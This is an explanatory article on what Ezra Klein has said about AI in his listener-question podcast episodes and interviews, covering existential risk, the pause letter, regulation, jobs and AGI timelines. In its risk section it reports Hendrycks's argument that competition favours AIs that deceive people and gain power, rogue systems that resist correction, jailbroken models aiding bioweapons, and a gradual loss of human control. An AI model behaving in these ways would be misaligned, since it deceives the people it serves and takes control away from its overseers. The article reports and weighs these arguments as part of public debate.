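# What Ezra Klein has told listeners about AI in his "Ask Me Anything" episodes

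## The listener-question episodes and how often AI came up

Ezra Klein is an American journalist who writes a column for The New York Times and hosts *The Ezra Klein Show*, a twice-weekly interview podcast. He previously ran Wonkblog, a policy blog at The Washington Post, and co-founded the news site Vox. The podcast has no fixed subject, and Klein told Steve Paulson of WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, that it has his name in the title because whatever he is thinking about ties it together. Most episodes are long conversations with a guest, but at least once every year since 2021 Klein has gone without one and answered questions from listeners. In April 2023, most of those questions were about artificial intelligence.

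### How the episodes work

Klein and his staff call these "Ask Me Anything" (AMA) episodes. The staff ask listeners to send questions by email or voicemail, then choose which ones to use. A colleague asks Klein the questions and follows up when an answer seems thin. Annie Galvin, a producer, asked them in 2021 and 2022, and Roge Karma, then the show's senior editor, asked them in April 2023. Claire Gordon has asked them since December 2023, first as senior editor and later as executive producer. Klein once described her role as representing the audience and making sure he really answers.

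*The Ezra Klein Show* receives far more listener questions than it can answer in an hour. Klein reported "hundreds and hundreds" of questions for *Ask Ezra Anything* (2021), and Galvin asked a small selection of them. The questions asked therefore reflect the staff's judgment at least as much as listeners' curiosity, which affects any count of how often AI came up.

Klein's answers are also looser than his columns. In *What I'm Thinking at the End of 2024* (2024), he groaned when Gordon opened by asking why he is a liberal and not a democratic socialist, and he protested that several of the "rapid fire" questions at the end were too hard to answer in thirty seconds. He seems to hear at least some of the questions for the first time while recording, so a passing remark in one of these episodes is weaker evidence of a settled view than a sentence he has written and edited.

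### The episodes from 2021 to 2026

AI was not among the advertised topics of the first two episodes. In August 2021 Galvin asked about the infrastructure bill, degrowth (the idea that rich countries should deliberately shrink their economies), single-payer health care, meditation and children's books. Her closest question to new technology was whether plant- and cell-based meat would ever be cheaper than animal meat. In June 2022 she asked whether climate change is a reason not to have children, whether Joe Biden should run again and what to make of a congressional hearing on U.F.O.s, according to the entry for *Is Climate Change a Reason to Avoid Having Children?* (2022) on Ezra's Bookshelf, a site that indexes the show. The only topic related to technology was Elon Musk's possible purchase of Twitter.

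Ten months later, by contrast, the questions were "overwhelmingly focused on artificial intelligence", Klein wrote in the summary of *Why A.I. Might Not Take Your Job or Supercharge the Economy* (2023). He added that normally no single topic dominates. Listeners asked whether AI threatens humanity's existence, whether robots will take their jobs, and how AI might improve their lives and their children's lives. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Klein had written a column on AI that same month, and an open letter had just asked the AI labs to pause.

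Karma and Klein spent the hour on those questions and their offshoots:

- the proposed pause, and whether to worry more about "rogue" systems (ones that pursue goals their makers did not intend and resist correction) or about the incentives of the companies and countries building AI;
- the need for a "public vision", Klein's phrase for a publicly decided account of what AI should be built to do;
- AI companions, meaning chatbots that people use as friends or partners, and whether they could relieve loneliness;
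- economic productivity and the chance of a utopia without work;
- whether AI is a normal technology or a "hyperobject", a thing too large and spread out to grasp as a whole.

All five items on the episode's reading list also dealt with AI or related computing: a 2022 survey of AI experts, a paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks on natural selection favoring AIs over humans, Meghan O'Gieblyn's book *God, Human, Animal, Machine*, work by the linguist Emily Bender on dehumanization, and an essay by Henry Farrell and Marion Fourcade on "high-tech modernism". No work on AI appears by title in the reading lists of the later AMA episodes.

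*Existential risk* from AI is the possibility that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. *Alignment* is the problem of making AI systems do what people want. *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Klein uses "alignment" more broadly than most researchers do, applying a term that engineers coined for machines to institutions. On The Last Invention, a podcast about AI rather than one of his own listener episodes, he said that the alignment problem is "first and foremost markets and geopolitics and corporations".

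By the end of 2023, AI was down to a single item. Gordon's first AMA episode, *How the Israel-Gaza Conversations Have Shaped My Thinking* (2023), came ten weeks into the war in Gaza. The staff's summary lists six specific subjects: whether AI can really replace human friendship, the war's effect on Klein's own relationships, the movement to boycott Israel, the removal of Kevin McCarthy as House speaker, the prospect of a Trump victory and Klein's struggles at school.

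Three AMA episodes followed in 2024, all influenced by the presidential election. In February, Klein had published an audio essay arguing that Biden looked unfit for the campaign and that the Democrats could choose another candidate at their convention. The essay drew thousands of responses, and he took questions on it in *Your Questions on Open Conventions, a Gaza Schism and Biden's Chances*. After the election, The New York Times released *You Had a Lot of Questions About the Election* as the podcast's first subscriber-only bonus episode. The end-of-year episode on 24 December covered politics, parenthood, burnout and the meaning of Klein's tattoo.

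In 2025, the discussion centred on Donald Trump's return to office. In *The Last 2 Months — and Next 2 Years — of U.S. Politics*, another episode for subscribers, Klein and Gordon discussed the risk of a constitutional crisis and how Democrats, businesses and universities were responding to the president. They returned to the administration in *What I Learned in 2025* (2025), and also discussed the state of the Democratic Party, how adrift young people are, and whether *Abundance*, the book Klein wrote with Derek Thompson, is centrist. Another round of questions, in the summer of 2026, covered "woke" politics, the Democratic Socialists of America, Klein's first singing lesson and a story that put him in a "secret society" with the investor Peter Thiel. Klein and Gordon also discussed the feedback on an interview with the conservative activist Christopher Rufo. That interview, *Chris Rufo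 Thinks the Right Can Control This. I Don't* (2026), is dated 30 June, so the AMA episode must be later.

| Date | Episode | Questioner | AI topics | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2021 | *Ask Ezra Anything* | Annie Galvin | None listed | Description |
| 14 June 2022 | *Is Climate Change a Reason to Avoid Having Children?* | Annie Galvin | None listed | Description |
| 7 April 2023 | *Why A.I. Might Not Take Your Job or Supercharge the Economy* | Roge Karma | Nearly the whole episode: existential risk, the pause, incentives, jobs, productivity, companions | Description |
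| 19 December 2023 | *How the Israel-Gaza Conversations Have Shaped My Thinking* | Claire Gordon | Whether AI can replace human friendship | Description |
| February 2024 | *Your Questions on Open Conventions* | Claire Gordon | No question on AI; one aside about GPT-4 | Transcript |
| Late 2024 (subscribers) | *You Had a Lot of Questions About the Election* | Claire Gordon | None listed | Description |
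| 24 December 2024 | *What I'm Thinking at the End of 2024* | Claire Gordon | No question on AI; one passing remark | Transcript |
| Early 2025 (subscribers) | *The Last 2 Months — and Next 2 Years* | Claire Gordon | None listed | Description |
| 5 December 2025 | *What I Learned in 2025* | Claire Gordon | None listed | Description |
| Summer 2026 | Listener questions, summer 2026 | Claire Gordon | None listed | Description |

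AI was an advertised topic in two of these ten episodes, both from 2023, and it dominated only one. That ratio slightly understates AI's place, because three of the ten had a political theme from the start, such as how to replace Biden, and were unlikely to include questions about AI. It was an advertised topic in two of the other seven.

The list leaves out *What I'm Thinking About at the End of 2022* and a second subscriber-only episode from 2025, and it stops in the summer of 2026, before the end-of-year episode usually comes out. The 2022 omission is the most likely to matter because ChatGPT was only weeks old then. If Klein discussed ChatGPT in that episode, the episodes began turning to AI a few months earlier than the table suggests.

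### Why the questions may have moved on

The table is weak evidence that listeners lost interest in AI, because Klein described the mailbag as a whole only for April 2023. For the later episodes, it is unclear whether listeners had stopped asking about AI or the staff had stopped choosing those questions.

The news is a likelier explanation than boredom. Gordon started on the show around the time of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and in the December 2024 episode Klein told her the show had been "a lot harder" since then. He also said he thinks of the podcast as continuous reporting, and that he would be doing his job badly if he did not actively report on the incoming Trump administration. The war, the election and the new administration could have filled an hour without anyone deciding to drop AI.

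Klein kept covering AI elsewhere on the podcast. In February 2026 he gave it a full episode of more than an hour and a half, *How Quickly Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (2026), about AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The staff may have been less inclined to use an AMA slot on AI because listeners could already hear Klein discuss it there. This is a guess, but it fits a show that can book a specialist whenever it wants one.

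### What a description can miss

For eight of the ten episodes, the table relies only on the published description, which is partly an advertisement and can leave out a lot. In the December 2024 episode, for example, Gordon asked thirteen questions, not counting follow-ups, and the description touches on only about half of them. The missing questions include ones about the filibuster, the pleasures of being a father, Klein's favorite X-Men and whether the United States would have a free and fair election in four years.

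The episode's one mention of AI is missing too. A listener had asked for a "vibe check" for 2025, and Klein was reluctant to end the year on his honest answer, that 2025 would be the year of the "Trump vibe". Just before he gave that answer, someone said, "Probably cool things are going to happen with AI. Maybe." The transcript has no speaker labels, but the context suggests Klein said it. It sounds more like stalling than a forecast.

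Perhaps more telling, AI did not come up in parts of that episode where it could have. Klein said he wants invention and technology much nearer the center of any social justice agenda, and gave mRNA vaccines, electric vehicles, clean cement and clean jet fuel as examples. When Gordon teased him as a techno-utopian, he answered that technology without good policy around it can drive inequality, illness and war, but again did not mention AI. When asked what he had changed his mind about that year, he talked about badly made regulations and California's high-speed rail.

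The February 2024 episode has a similar aside. A caller from Maryland worried that a candidate chosen in August would have only three months to campaign. Klein was unconcerned, partly because ads no longer take long to make. He said you could ask GPT-4 for a good ad for Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, and have one almost at once. He treated GPT-4 as an ordinary office tool, less than a year after he and Karma had discussed in an earlier episode whether such systems might threaten humanity. But this was one line in an argument about campaign schedules, so it is weak evidence of his views on AI.

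Both transcripts are machine-made and contain errors. In the February one, Moore becomes "Westmore" and the podcast becomes the "Asher Client Show", so the exact wording of any remark is a little uncertain. These errors don't affect the larger point that AI came up briefly in both of the later episodes with a full transcript, without any listener having asked about it. The same may well be true of the episodes that have only a description. "None listed" in the table means only that AI was not an advertised topic.

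## Existential risk, the pause and regulation

In his description of the April 2023 episode of The Ezra Klein Show, Klein said briefly that he had "mixed feelings" about calls for a pause and worried less about rogue AI than about the incentives of the companies and countries building it. Most of the reasoning below comes from outside the AMA episodes. The fullest source is an interview on AI policy that Klein gave in July 2023 to Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast.

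### Whether AI threatens humanity

When listeners asked about existential risk, Klein ranked rogue AI second among the dangers, which doesn't rule it out as a real one. In July, he told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't saying people were wrong to see AI as the most dangerous thing humanity has ever made. But he expected AI to go bad in "a more banal way": somebody dies, critical infrastructure goes offline, or a huge scam costs masses of people their money.

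One of the works on the episode's reading list, the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, is a common source for the claim that AI researchers fear extinction. The research group AI Impacts wrote to about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2021, and 738 of them (17%) replied. Only some of these answered a question about extinction, which came in two versions. In the broad version, 149 people estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. In the narrow version, 162 people estimated the probability of the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%.

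These medians are inconsistent, because an outcome can't be less likely than one particular way of reaching it. Respondents were probably giving rough impressions. The survey is decent evidence that many AI researchers took loss of control seriously, but its specific numbers aren't reliable.

### Rogue AI and the race to build it

Klein gave 80,000 Hours an example to show why he puts incentives first. In it, a model is good enough to help someone make a bioweapon, and its makers know that users can easily "jailbreak" it (get around its safety rules). He did not think the models of 2023 were that good. A court then finds emails in which OpenAI staff warned that the model wasn't ready, while the leadership insisted on beating Google to market. The model in this example has no goals of its own. It does what a user asks, and the harm happens because the company released it too early for fear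 of losing to Google.

Dan Hendrycks's paper on the reading list, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes the same worry about competition much further. Natural selection needs variation, a way to pass traits on, and differences in how well the variants spread. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet these conditions because developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones and drop the ones that lose. A company that lets its AI act without waiting for approval may beat one that checks everything. He expects the systems that survive many rounds of this competition to take over human roles, deceive people and gain power. He calls such systems selfish because they spread at others' expense, whether or not they feel anything.

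Selection can also work in people's favor. Dog breeders have produced friendly dogs, and few customers want a deceitful assistant. But buyers can only select for what they can observe, so a system that merely looks honest may sell as well as an honest one.

*The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, an essay by Henry Farrell and Marion Fourcade that was also on the list, describes how an algorithm could govern people badly while working exactly as its owner intended. "High-tech modernism" is their name for using machine learning to organize social, economic and political life. Algorithms sort people into categories, as bureaucracies do, and adjust to feedback, as markets do. But while a shopper can see a price and an applicant can read a form, people usually can't see how an algorithm has sorted them or what it learned from their behavior.

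Hendrycks's argument complicates Klein's ranking, though. If competition produces rogue systems, then someone who worries about incentives is already worrying about a cause of rogue AI. Klein came close to this view in his December interview with The Last Invention, *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* (2025). He said companies and governments will first try to win the competition with each other and only then worry about what it means for the human race. He thought this was true even of lab leaders who care deeply about safety, because they can justify quite a bit once they believe that being first matters most.

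The two worries are the same only if competition is the whole problem, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, thinks it isn't. He expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with current methods. Klein had him on his show in October 2025 and asked why a catastrophe was so likely. *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* replayed a clip in which Yudkowsky called it a "straight line extrapolation". He argued that a powerful system gets what it most wants, which is not people living happily ever after, and so people die.

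That argument would apply even to a single public laboratory with no rivals and in no hurry, as long as its researchers didn't know how to give a system the goals they intended. Ending the competition would give researchers more time, but they would still have to solve that problem.

This is a strong objection to Klein's claim that alignment is "first and foremost" about markets, geopolitics and corporations. His account of incentives explains why a company might release a dangerous system, but it doesn't show that the company could have built a safe one. Klein himself gave some of the evidence for this objection in 2023, when he told 80,000 Hours that AI companies didn't yet know how to explain what their systems were doing.

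Klein's best answer to Yudkowsky is his argument against "fast takeoff", the idea that an AI could improve itself into something unstoppable within hours or months. In *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I* he rejected the idea because he thought it stacked too many assumptions and that there was "way too much friction in the world". He found it much more plausible that people would lose control slowly, by handing decisions to AI one at a time. Each handover would be reasonable, but within 20 to 40 years nobody would understand the systems running large parts of society.

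Friction would give people time to notice a failure, but not the knowledge to repair a system whose goals had turned out wrong, and a slow loss of control may be just as permanent as a fast one. The main question is whether safe AI is merely expensive or whether nobody yet knows how to build it. In the first case, better incentives could get companies to pay for it. In the second, the only incentive that helps is one that makes them stop, which is roughly what Yudkowsky wants.

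### The pause letter and Klein's alternative

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the pause letter about two weeks before the AMA episode. The letter's signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and use the time to agree on safety rules. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused to pause.

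Klein had some sympathy with the aim. The New York Times's reading list for his March 2023 interview with the journalist Kelsey Piper included "Let's Think About Slowing Down A.I." by Katja Grace, who also led the 2022 survey. Wiblin remembered Klein as "kind of positive" about slowing down.

By July his objection was largely political. He told 80,000 Hours that "We're going to slow you down" was not a winning position, and neither was asking for a pause because AI might kill everybody. He preferred to slow AI down by forcing it to be better, with companies required to meet some standard before they could release a product. His example was interpretability, the ability to explain why a system produces the output it does. He thought advocates could win a political fight for a standard that would make the major systems of the day "null and void". Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader,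 had already included explainability in his framework for AI legislation, even though people had told him it might be impossible.

Klein's rule would in effect be a pause, and possibly a much longer one than the letter proposed. The letter called for at least six months, whereas Klein's rule would last until someone worked out how to explain the models, which he admitted might never happen. Its advantage over a fixed pause is that companies would have a reason to pay for useful research that could end it.

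Klein's rule, however, would apply at release, whereas the signatories wanted to stop training. A company could keep building more powerful systems and using them internally, so the rule would come too late for anyone who fears rogue AI. The timing matters less for rushed products, which Klein saw as the main danger.

He also wanted to make the companies that build the underlying models more liable for harm, and compared this with ordinary consumer law. A microwave's manufacturer isn't responsible if he hits someone with it, but is responsible if it blows up because it was badly made. An AI company would answer for harms it could reasonably have predicted, prevented or tested for, and courts would argue over what "reasonably" means. The threat of a lawsuit would give companies a reason to test thoroughly before release. Liability works poorly for existential risk, though, because nobody can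 sue after an extinction, and a company can't pay for damage worth more than it owns.

Wiblin took him through several other proposals:

| Proposal | Klein's view in July 2023 | His main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits before release | Good in theory, and worth money and talent | Auditors don't understand the models well enough, so an audit could give false reassurance |
| Government licenses to train large models | Undecided; he had "gone back and forth" | Google, Meta and Microsoft could meet the requirements easily, and smaller rivals could not |
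| An international agency like the one for nuclear energy | Not opposed, but he struggled to see it working | Uranium is hard to get and enrich, and no one would bomb Brazil for building a good AI model |
| Large public spending on safety research | Strongly in favor | Calling it a "Manhattan Project" would not win votes |

All of this depended on how fast AI would improve. Klein told 80,000 Hours that auditing made a lot of sense if progress was gradual. If progress became extremely fast, policy would lag so far behind that there would be almost nothing to do "but hope for the best". He thought gradual progress more likely, though he said he didn't trust any view he held on the subject. That is a large concession, because his program has little to offer if progress is rapid, which is the case that worries people like Yudkowsky most.

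He was also impatient with friends who, he said, were terrified of extinction but hadn't read Schumer's speech on AI and didn't know who Representative Ted Lieu was. In his experience, about seven people end up mattering on any given policy, and he said anyone worried about AI should find out who they are and whom they listen to.

### The public vision

Regulation of this kind restricts what companies may release. In the AMA episode, Klein went further by calling for a public vision of what people want AI to do. The same month, he invited Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Blueprint for an A.I. Bill of Rights in the Biden White House, onto The Ezra Klein Show. The episode, *What Biden's Top A.I. Thinker Concluded We Should Do*, covered regulation and a possible "public option" for AI development.

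Klein told 80,000 Hours that he wanted the government to hire perhaps 300 excellent AI experts, at salaries competitive with the industry's, to advise, regulate and audit. They might also build models for things the public wants but no company can make money from. If AI later became more dangerous, the government could use the same institutions to work on safety.

One difficulty is deciding who writes the vision. Klein complained in the same interview that policymakers relied to a "weird" degree on the people building AI, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. A vision based on these executives' advice could closely resemble their companies' plans. Hiring experts directly would help, but officials and voters would still have to agree on what they want from AI.

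Klein applied the idea to the government in March 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda*. The economist Tyler Cowen asked how the federal government should prepare for AGI and suggested that laying people off was an early step. At the time, Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was firing federal workers, and some of its defenders described this as preparation for AI. Klein replied that the government first had to decide what it wanted the AI to do. He said alignment was a constant question for near-term systems too, not only for a superintelligence that might turn everyone into paperclips.

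Klein used drug development as an example. If AI produces many more promising molecules, the next bottleneck is testing them, which takes laboratory animals, human volunteers and officials to review the results. Some agencies might therefore need more staff, at least for a while.

Cowen pressed Klein with a harder case, a foreign aid agency that used AGI and about 350 employees to give away more money than before. Klein could imagine supporting it, but he said on Conversations with Tyler that AGI was hardly doing anything in the example. In his view, the improvement came from having a coherent idea of what foreign aid is for and being willing to upend the bureaucracy to achieve it, which a government could already do. Klein may have understated AGI's role, since replacing most of an agency's staff was the point of Cowen's question, though an AI can't settle whether a country wants to give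 aid.

Klein was still talking about the public vision for AI in 2026, when he spoke with the MS NOW host Chris Hayes at a conference of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. According to the summary of the *Why Is This Happening?* episode *AI and the Public Good with Ezra Klein* (2026), they discussed an approach meant to maximize AI's benefits for the public. The summary includes no specific proposals and doesn't make clear whether Klein had developed the idea further.

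### Regulating before a disaster

In 2023 Klein told 80,000 Hours that he expected something to go wrong with AI and that this would prompt Congress to begin legislating. He said advocates should have detailed, well-tested proposals ready for that moment, because politicians in a crisis use whatever ideas are already around.

By December 2025, Klein was more worried about how a disaster would change the law. In *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I*, he disagreed with the investor Marc Andreessen, who blames excessive fear for holding back nuclear power and doesn't want the same to happen to AI. Klein agreed that governments overregulate nuclear power, but he traced the worst of it to accidents such as Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, since frightened people don't calmly compare nuclear plants with coal plants. He predicted that Andreessen's hands-off approach would eventually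 slow AI down by making a frightening accident, and then a crackdown, more likely.

He had also moved further from the pause. He said that stopping AI progress was not possible or plausible, "or even necessarily desirable". He still wanted outside testing and better information about what happens inside the labs, but he doubted that anyone would act on a warning. Policymakers want AI to be fast, safe and "ours", but they usually put beating China first. Yet he was surprised that the Trump administration was selling advanced chips to China. The sales suggest that commercial interests can outweigh even geopolitics, which fits his emphasis on corporate incentives.

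By then, his advice was to start with smaller problems, above all protecting children from AI companions. He argued that a society that couldn't do that shouldn't expect to find policy answers to existential risk, and compared it to lifting hand weights before attempting a record deadlift. The comparison is only partly convincing. Passing a law on children's chatbots would give legislators practice and might build public trust, but it wouldn't teach anyone how to inspect a frontier lab or negotiate with China. Near-term rules are also unlikely to help much if AI improves quickly, a weakness his 2023 proposals shared.

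Klein has also covered AI regulation in ordinary episodes of his New York Times podcast. In one, he interviewed Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. Bores was running for Congress while a political action committee called Leading the Future spent millions of dollars against him. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was one of its major donors. In 2023 Klein had worried that companies would cut corners to beat each other to market. In the Bores interview he also asked how much influence their money would have over the rules.

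## Jobs, productivity and the pace of change

Klein's policy ideas depended on how fast AI would change things, and in spring 2023 he seemed to give two different views of that pace. On 12 March, in his New York Times column *This Changes Everything* (2023), he argued that AI was moving too fast for society to keep up. Less than four weeks later, in the April AMA episode, he doubted that AI would make productivity soar.

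### Fast technology, slow economy

In the column, Klein compared AI with the first weeks of Covid, when infections were growing exponentially but daily life still looked normal. Governments couldn't make policy as fast as the virus spread, and he suspected that some of the lasting political damage came from that rush. He quoted Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought AI would probably need only years, and perhaps only months, to go from a "large impact on the world" to an "unrecognizably transformed world". Klein concluded that people must either adapt faster or make an enforceable decision to slow AI down, and that even doing both might not be enough. In the podcast episode *My View on A.I.* he warned that change might soon come faster than is safe for society.

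Christiano's forecast was much bolder than Klein's own claims. Klein said he could no longer picture the world 10 or 20 years ahead, and he allowed that the developers might run into an unexpected barrier.

Klein gave his fullest reasons for doubting a productivity boom in a May 2023 column, *Beyond the ‘Matrix’ Theory of the Mind*, rather than in the AMA episode. He recommended the episode to listeners of the column's audio version. His argument in the column began with the internet, which he said had not lived up to its promise. As Bownds (2023) summarized it on MindBlog, the internet gave people more information than they could process, and constant multitasking made their thinking shallower and their bodies more stressed.

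Klein expected language models to repeat the pattern by distracting people more than they helped them focus. The models of 2023 often made things up, so he thought companies would first use them where mistakes hardly matter. Slashdot's *The Problem with the Matrix Theory of AI-Assisted Human Learning* lists his examples, including video games, song mash-ups and children's shows. But the work that matters most for economic growth needs reliable answers. He also did not see a model's ability to write documents of almost any length as a pure gain, because he had learned from the digital age that more is not always better. Colleagues may lose as much time reading a document as its writer saved.

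The "Matrix" in the column's title is the film in which characters download knowledge through a port in the head. Klein still criticized that picture of the mind in 2026, when he interviewed Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, for The Ezra Klein Show episode *How Fast Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* He told Clark that people get their ideas from the labor of learning and writing first drafts, so a worker who hands that labor to a machine may feel productive while thinking less.

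The claim about reliability has held up least well. Software is valuable and has to work, yet Clark said that Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing "comfortably the majority" of the company's code. There is more support for the claim about distraction, as Klein told Clark he couldn't quite tell whether people running swarms of AI agents were more productive or just busier.

The March column and the AMA answer conflict less than they appear to, because a technology can upset a society without making it much richer. Klein thought the internet had done roughly that. But his doubts are hard to reconcile with the Christiano quotation, because a world that AI has transformed beyond recognition within a few years would almost certainly have an unusual economy too.

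### Work and its absence

According to the extracts in New Savanna's *Ezra Klein reflects on AI* (2023), Klein said in the AMA episode that much "knowledge work", such as drafting documents as a young lawyer, follows rules, and he compared it with the assembly-line jobs that machines had already taken over. He said employers call such work creative or meaningful because they need people to do it. He had written plenty of marketing copy himself and didn't think it was the best use of anyone's "precious years on the spinning blue orb".

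The linguist Emily Bender and others object that people belittle their own minds when they compare them to language models. Klein agreed, but said that society had treated people as machines long before AI, and that AI might eventually help end this. He imagined two people, one who writes takeover contracts 80 hours a week and one who spends that time in the park with friends and books. People now congratulate the first, he said, and ask the second when they are going to do something with their life. He thought these values would one day look "incredibly sick".

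Klein ruled out a change in values about work within two, five or ten years, and spoke instead of 25, 50, 100 or even 150. Karma brought up John Maynard Keynes's 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, which predicted a working week of about 15 hours. Klein agreed that Keynes had been wrong about how much people would work, but said values do shift, as they had with the arrival of agriculture, cities and democracy. He expected religions to have a lot to say about the next shift, and gave the example of Shabbat, the Jewish day of rest, which he regards as a criticism of an economy built around work. He also admitted that he had absorbed the work ethic himself and didn't expect to lose it by the age of 55.

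Klein said, "I don't believe in utopias, but I do believe in change." His main condition was that people who lose their jobs must not become poor or be seen as useless. Otherwise, he said, automation would be a punishment that society inflicts "so the owners of A.I. capital can make more money". He called this a choice, citing the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, and thought it was a good time for more radical politics.

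If AI took over contract law in ten years but society took fifty to stop measuring people by their jobs, a generation of former lawyers would still be judged by the work they had lost. Klein's answer depends on finding a way to support them, and three years later he had not heard one he liked. When Clark suggested longer unemployment benefits and apprenticeships, Klein called that kind of answer "depressing" and said retraining programs had a poor record.

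### Hyperobject or normal technology

In his summary of the AMA episode for The Ezra Klein Show, Klein wrote that he thought of AI "less as a normal technology and more as a 'hyper object.'" The philosopher Timothy Morton popularized the word. The usual example is global warming, because no one can point to the climate the way they can point to a flood.

*This Changes Everything* helps explain why the word appealed to Klein. He wrote there that nobody understood these systems and it wasn't clear anybody could. Engineers can describe in general terms how a model predicts the next word, but the details consist of billions of arithmetic operations. He also thought lists of likely effects, such as lost jobs or cyberattacks, did little to prepare people, because "What's coming will be weirder."

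Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for the opposite view two years later. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they rejected both utopian and dystopian forecasts for treating AI as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable either.

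Much of their case is about delay. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan distinguishes between the invention of a method, the products that companies build with it, and the time people and organizations take to adopt those products and adapt to them. A better model directly speeds up only the first. He also argues that a system's power depends partly on the environment in which people use it. For example, a mediocre system with the authority to move money or sign contracts can do more than a brilliant one without it. The Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025) quotes him as saying that this environment "is something that we control".

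Klein interviewed Narayanan on The Ezra Klein Show in October 2026, in the episode *Intelligence Isn't Power*. In his introduction, he acknowledged that the essay was "extremely influential". He described the nature of AI as "a simple but hard question", with answers ranging from an "alien mind" to a familiar kind of technology. Unlike in 2023, he didn't say which side he was on. The introduction doesn't show which of Narayanan's arguments he accepted or resisted in the interview.

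Klein's views in two earlier interviews partly match Narayanan's. He told Clark that good policies already exist but are very hard to get through the political system, and he wondered whether people overstate how much a shortage of intelligence holds society back, which is close to the title of the Narayanan episode. A hyperobject can also be a normal technology in Narayanan's sense, as the internet is, though nobody sees the whole of it. Their main disagreement is over speed. In The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), an interview with Ben Buchanan, who had been the top AI adviser in the Biden White House, Klein resisted the comparison with older technologies because electricity and railroads took a long time to build, whereas AI would arrive much faster.

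### When Klein expected AGI

Klein's guests often made forecasts too, and it is easy to credit him with theirs.

| Occasion | Klein's own view | Forecast by someone else |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023, *This Changes Everything* | No longer possible to picture the world 10 or 20 years ahead | Christiano: a transformed world within years, perhaps months, of AI's first large impact |
| April 2023, AMA episode | A possible change in how society values work, in 25 to 150 years | None |
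| March 2025, Buchanan interview | AGI within two to three years | Buchanan: something like AGI in about four years, though perhaps not the full definition |
| December 2025, The Last Invention | A gradual loss of human control, in 20 to 40 years or less | Yudkowsky: superhuman AI kills everyone if anyone builds it with current methods |
| Early 2026, Clark interview | Models that do useful work on their own "are here now" | Clark: graduate unemployment higher in three years, "but not by much" |

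The clearest change came in March 2025. People in AI labs and government had been telling Klein that AGI would come within two to three years, during Donald Trump's second term, and he said, "I think they're right." By AGI he meant a system that could do basically anything a person can do at a computer, and do it better than most people. Buchanan, who disliked the term, was more cautious and expected systems that came close to the usual definition of AGI without quite meeting it. According to Lee (2025), in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, Buchanan expected transformative AI before the end of the decade.

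Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus immediately objected to Klein's forecast in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, giving AGI "almost zero chance" of arriving in that time. He argued that language models still couldn't reliably apply an abstract idea to unfamiliar cases or keep track of individuals without inventing facts, problems he had listed in a 2001 book. He also complained that Klein relied on industry insiders with a reason to believe in AGI. He missed Klein's skepticism of 2023, when Klein had found much of the models' output "surprisingly hollow".

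The complaint about insiders was fair, but Marcus's evidence of a slowdown has not held up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), by the research group METR, reports the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. By November 2026 it was up to 27 hours for the best public models on new and harder tasks, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months. These are mostly software tasks with computer-checkable answers, so the results don't settle whether AI can do everything people do at a computer. Klein's three-year period ends in March 2028.

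He made this forecast in an ordinary interview. Neither of the later AMA episodes with a full transcript, both from 2024, includes a date for AGI.

### The jobs argument in 2026

Even when he expected AGI soon, Klein did not predict that most people would lose their jobs at once. He told Buchanan that the effects would be destabilizing because they would be uneven. He gave the example of marketing, where new firms might consist of one person overseeing seven AI systems, and unemployment among marketing graduates might triple. He wasn't convinced that software engineers would fare as badly, because cheaper software would create more demand for it.

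Klein told Clark that a partial loss of jobs worried him more than a sudden collapse, because governments respond to emergencies, as they did to Covid. But if only some graduates in a few industries can't find work, people can tell them they should have gone to a better school. He thought the United States had treated workers displaced by Chinese imports in much the same way. He also worried about training, since people become good at a job by first doing it at an average level, and AI could already do many things better than the median college graduate. Clark said Anthropic employed more software engineers than two years earlier, but that the value of junior staff had become "more dubious".

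A few months later, Klein made the more hopeful case in his column *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen* (2026). He noted that US unemployment was 4.3% in March 2026, compared with 4.4% in March 2020, and that demand for software engineers was booming. He suggested that companies blaming layoffs on AI might be reversing earlier overhiring and telling investors an exciting story.

Klein then borrowed two arguments from academics. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, argues that something is always scarce. Farming made food plentiful, factories did the same for goods, and AI may do it for technical knowledge. As people get richer, they spend more on things where the human element matters, such as tutors who know their children. Klein's own example was that there are more baristas than ever, even though home espresso machines are everywhere.

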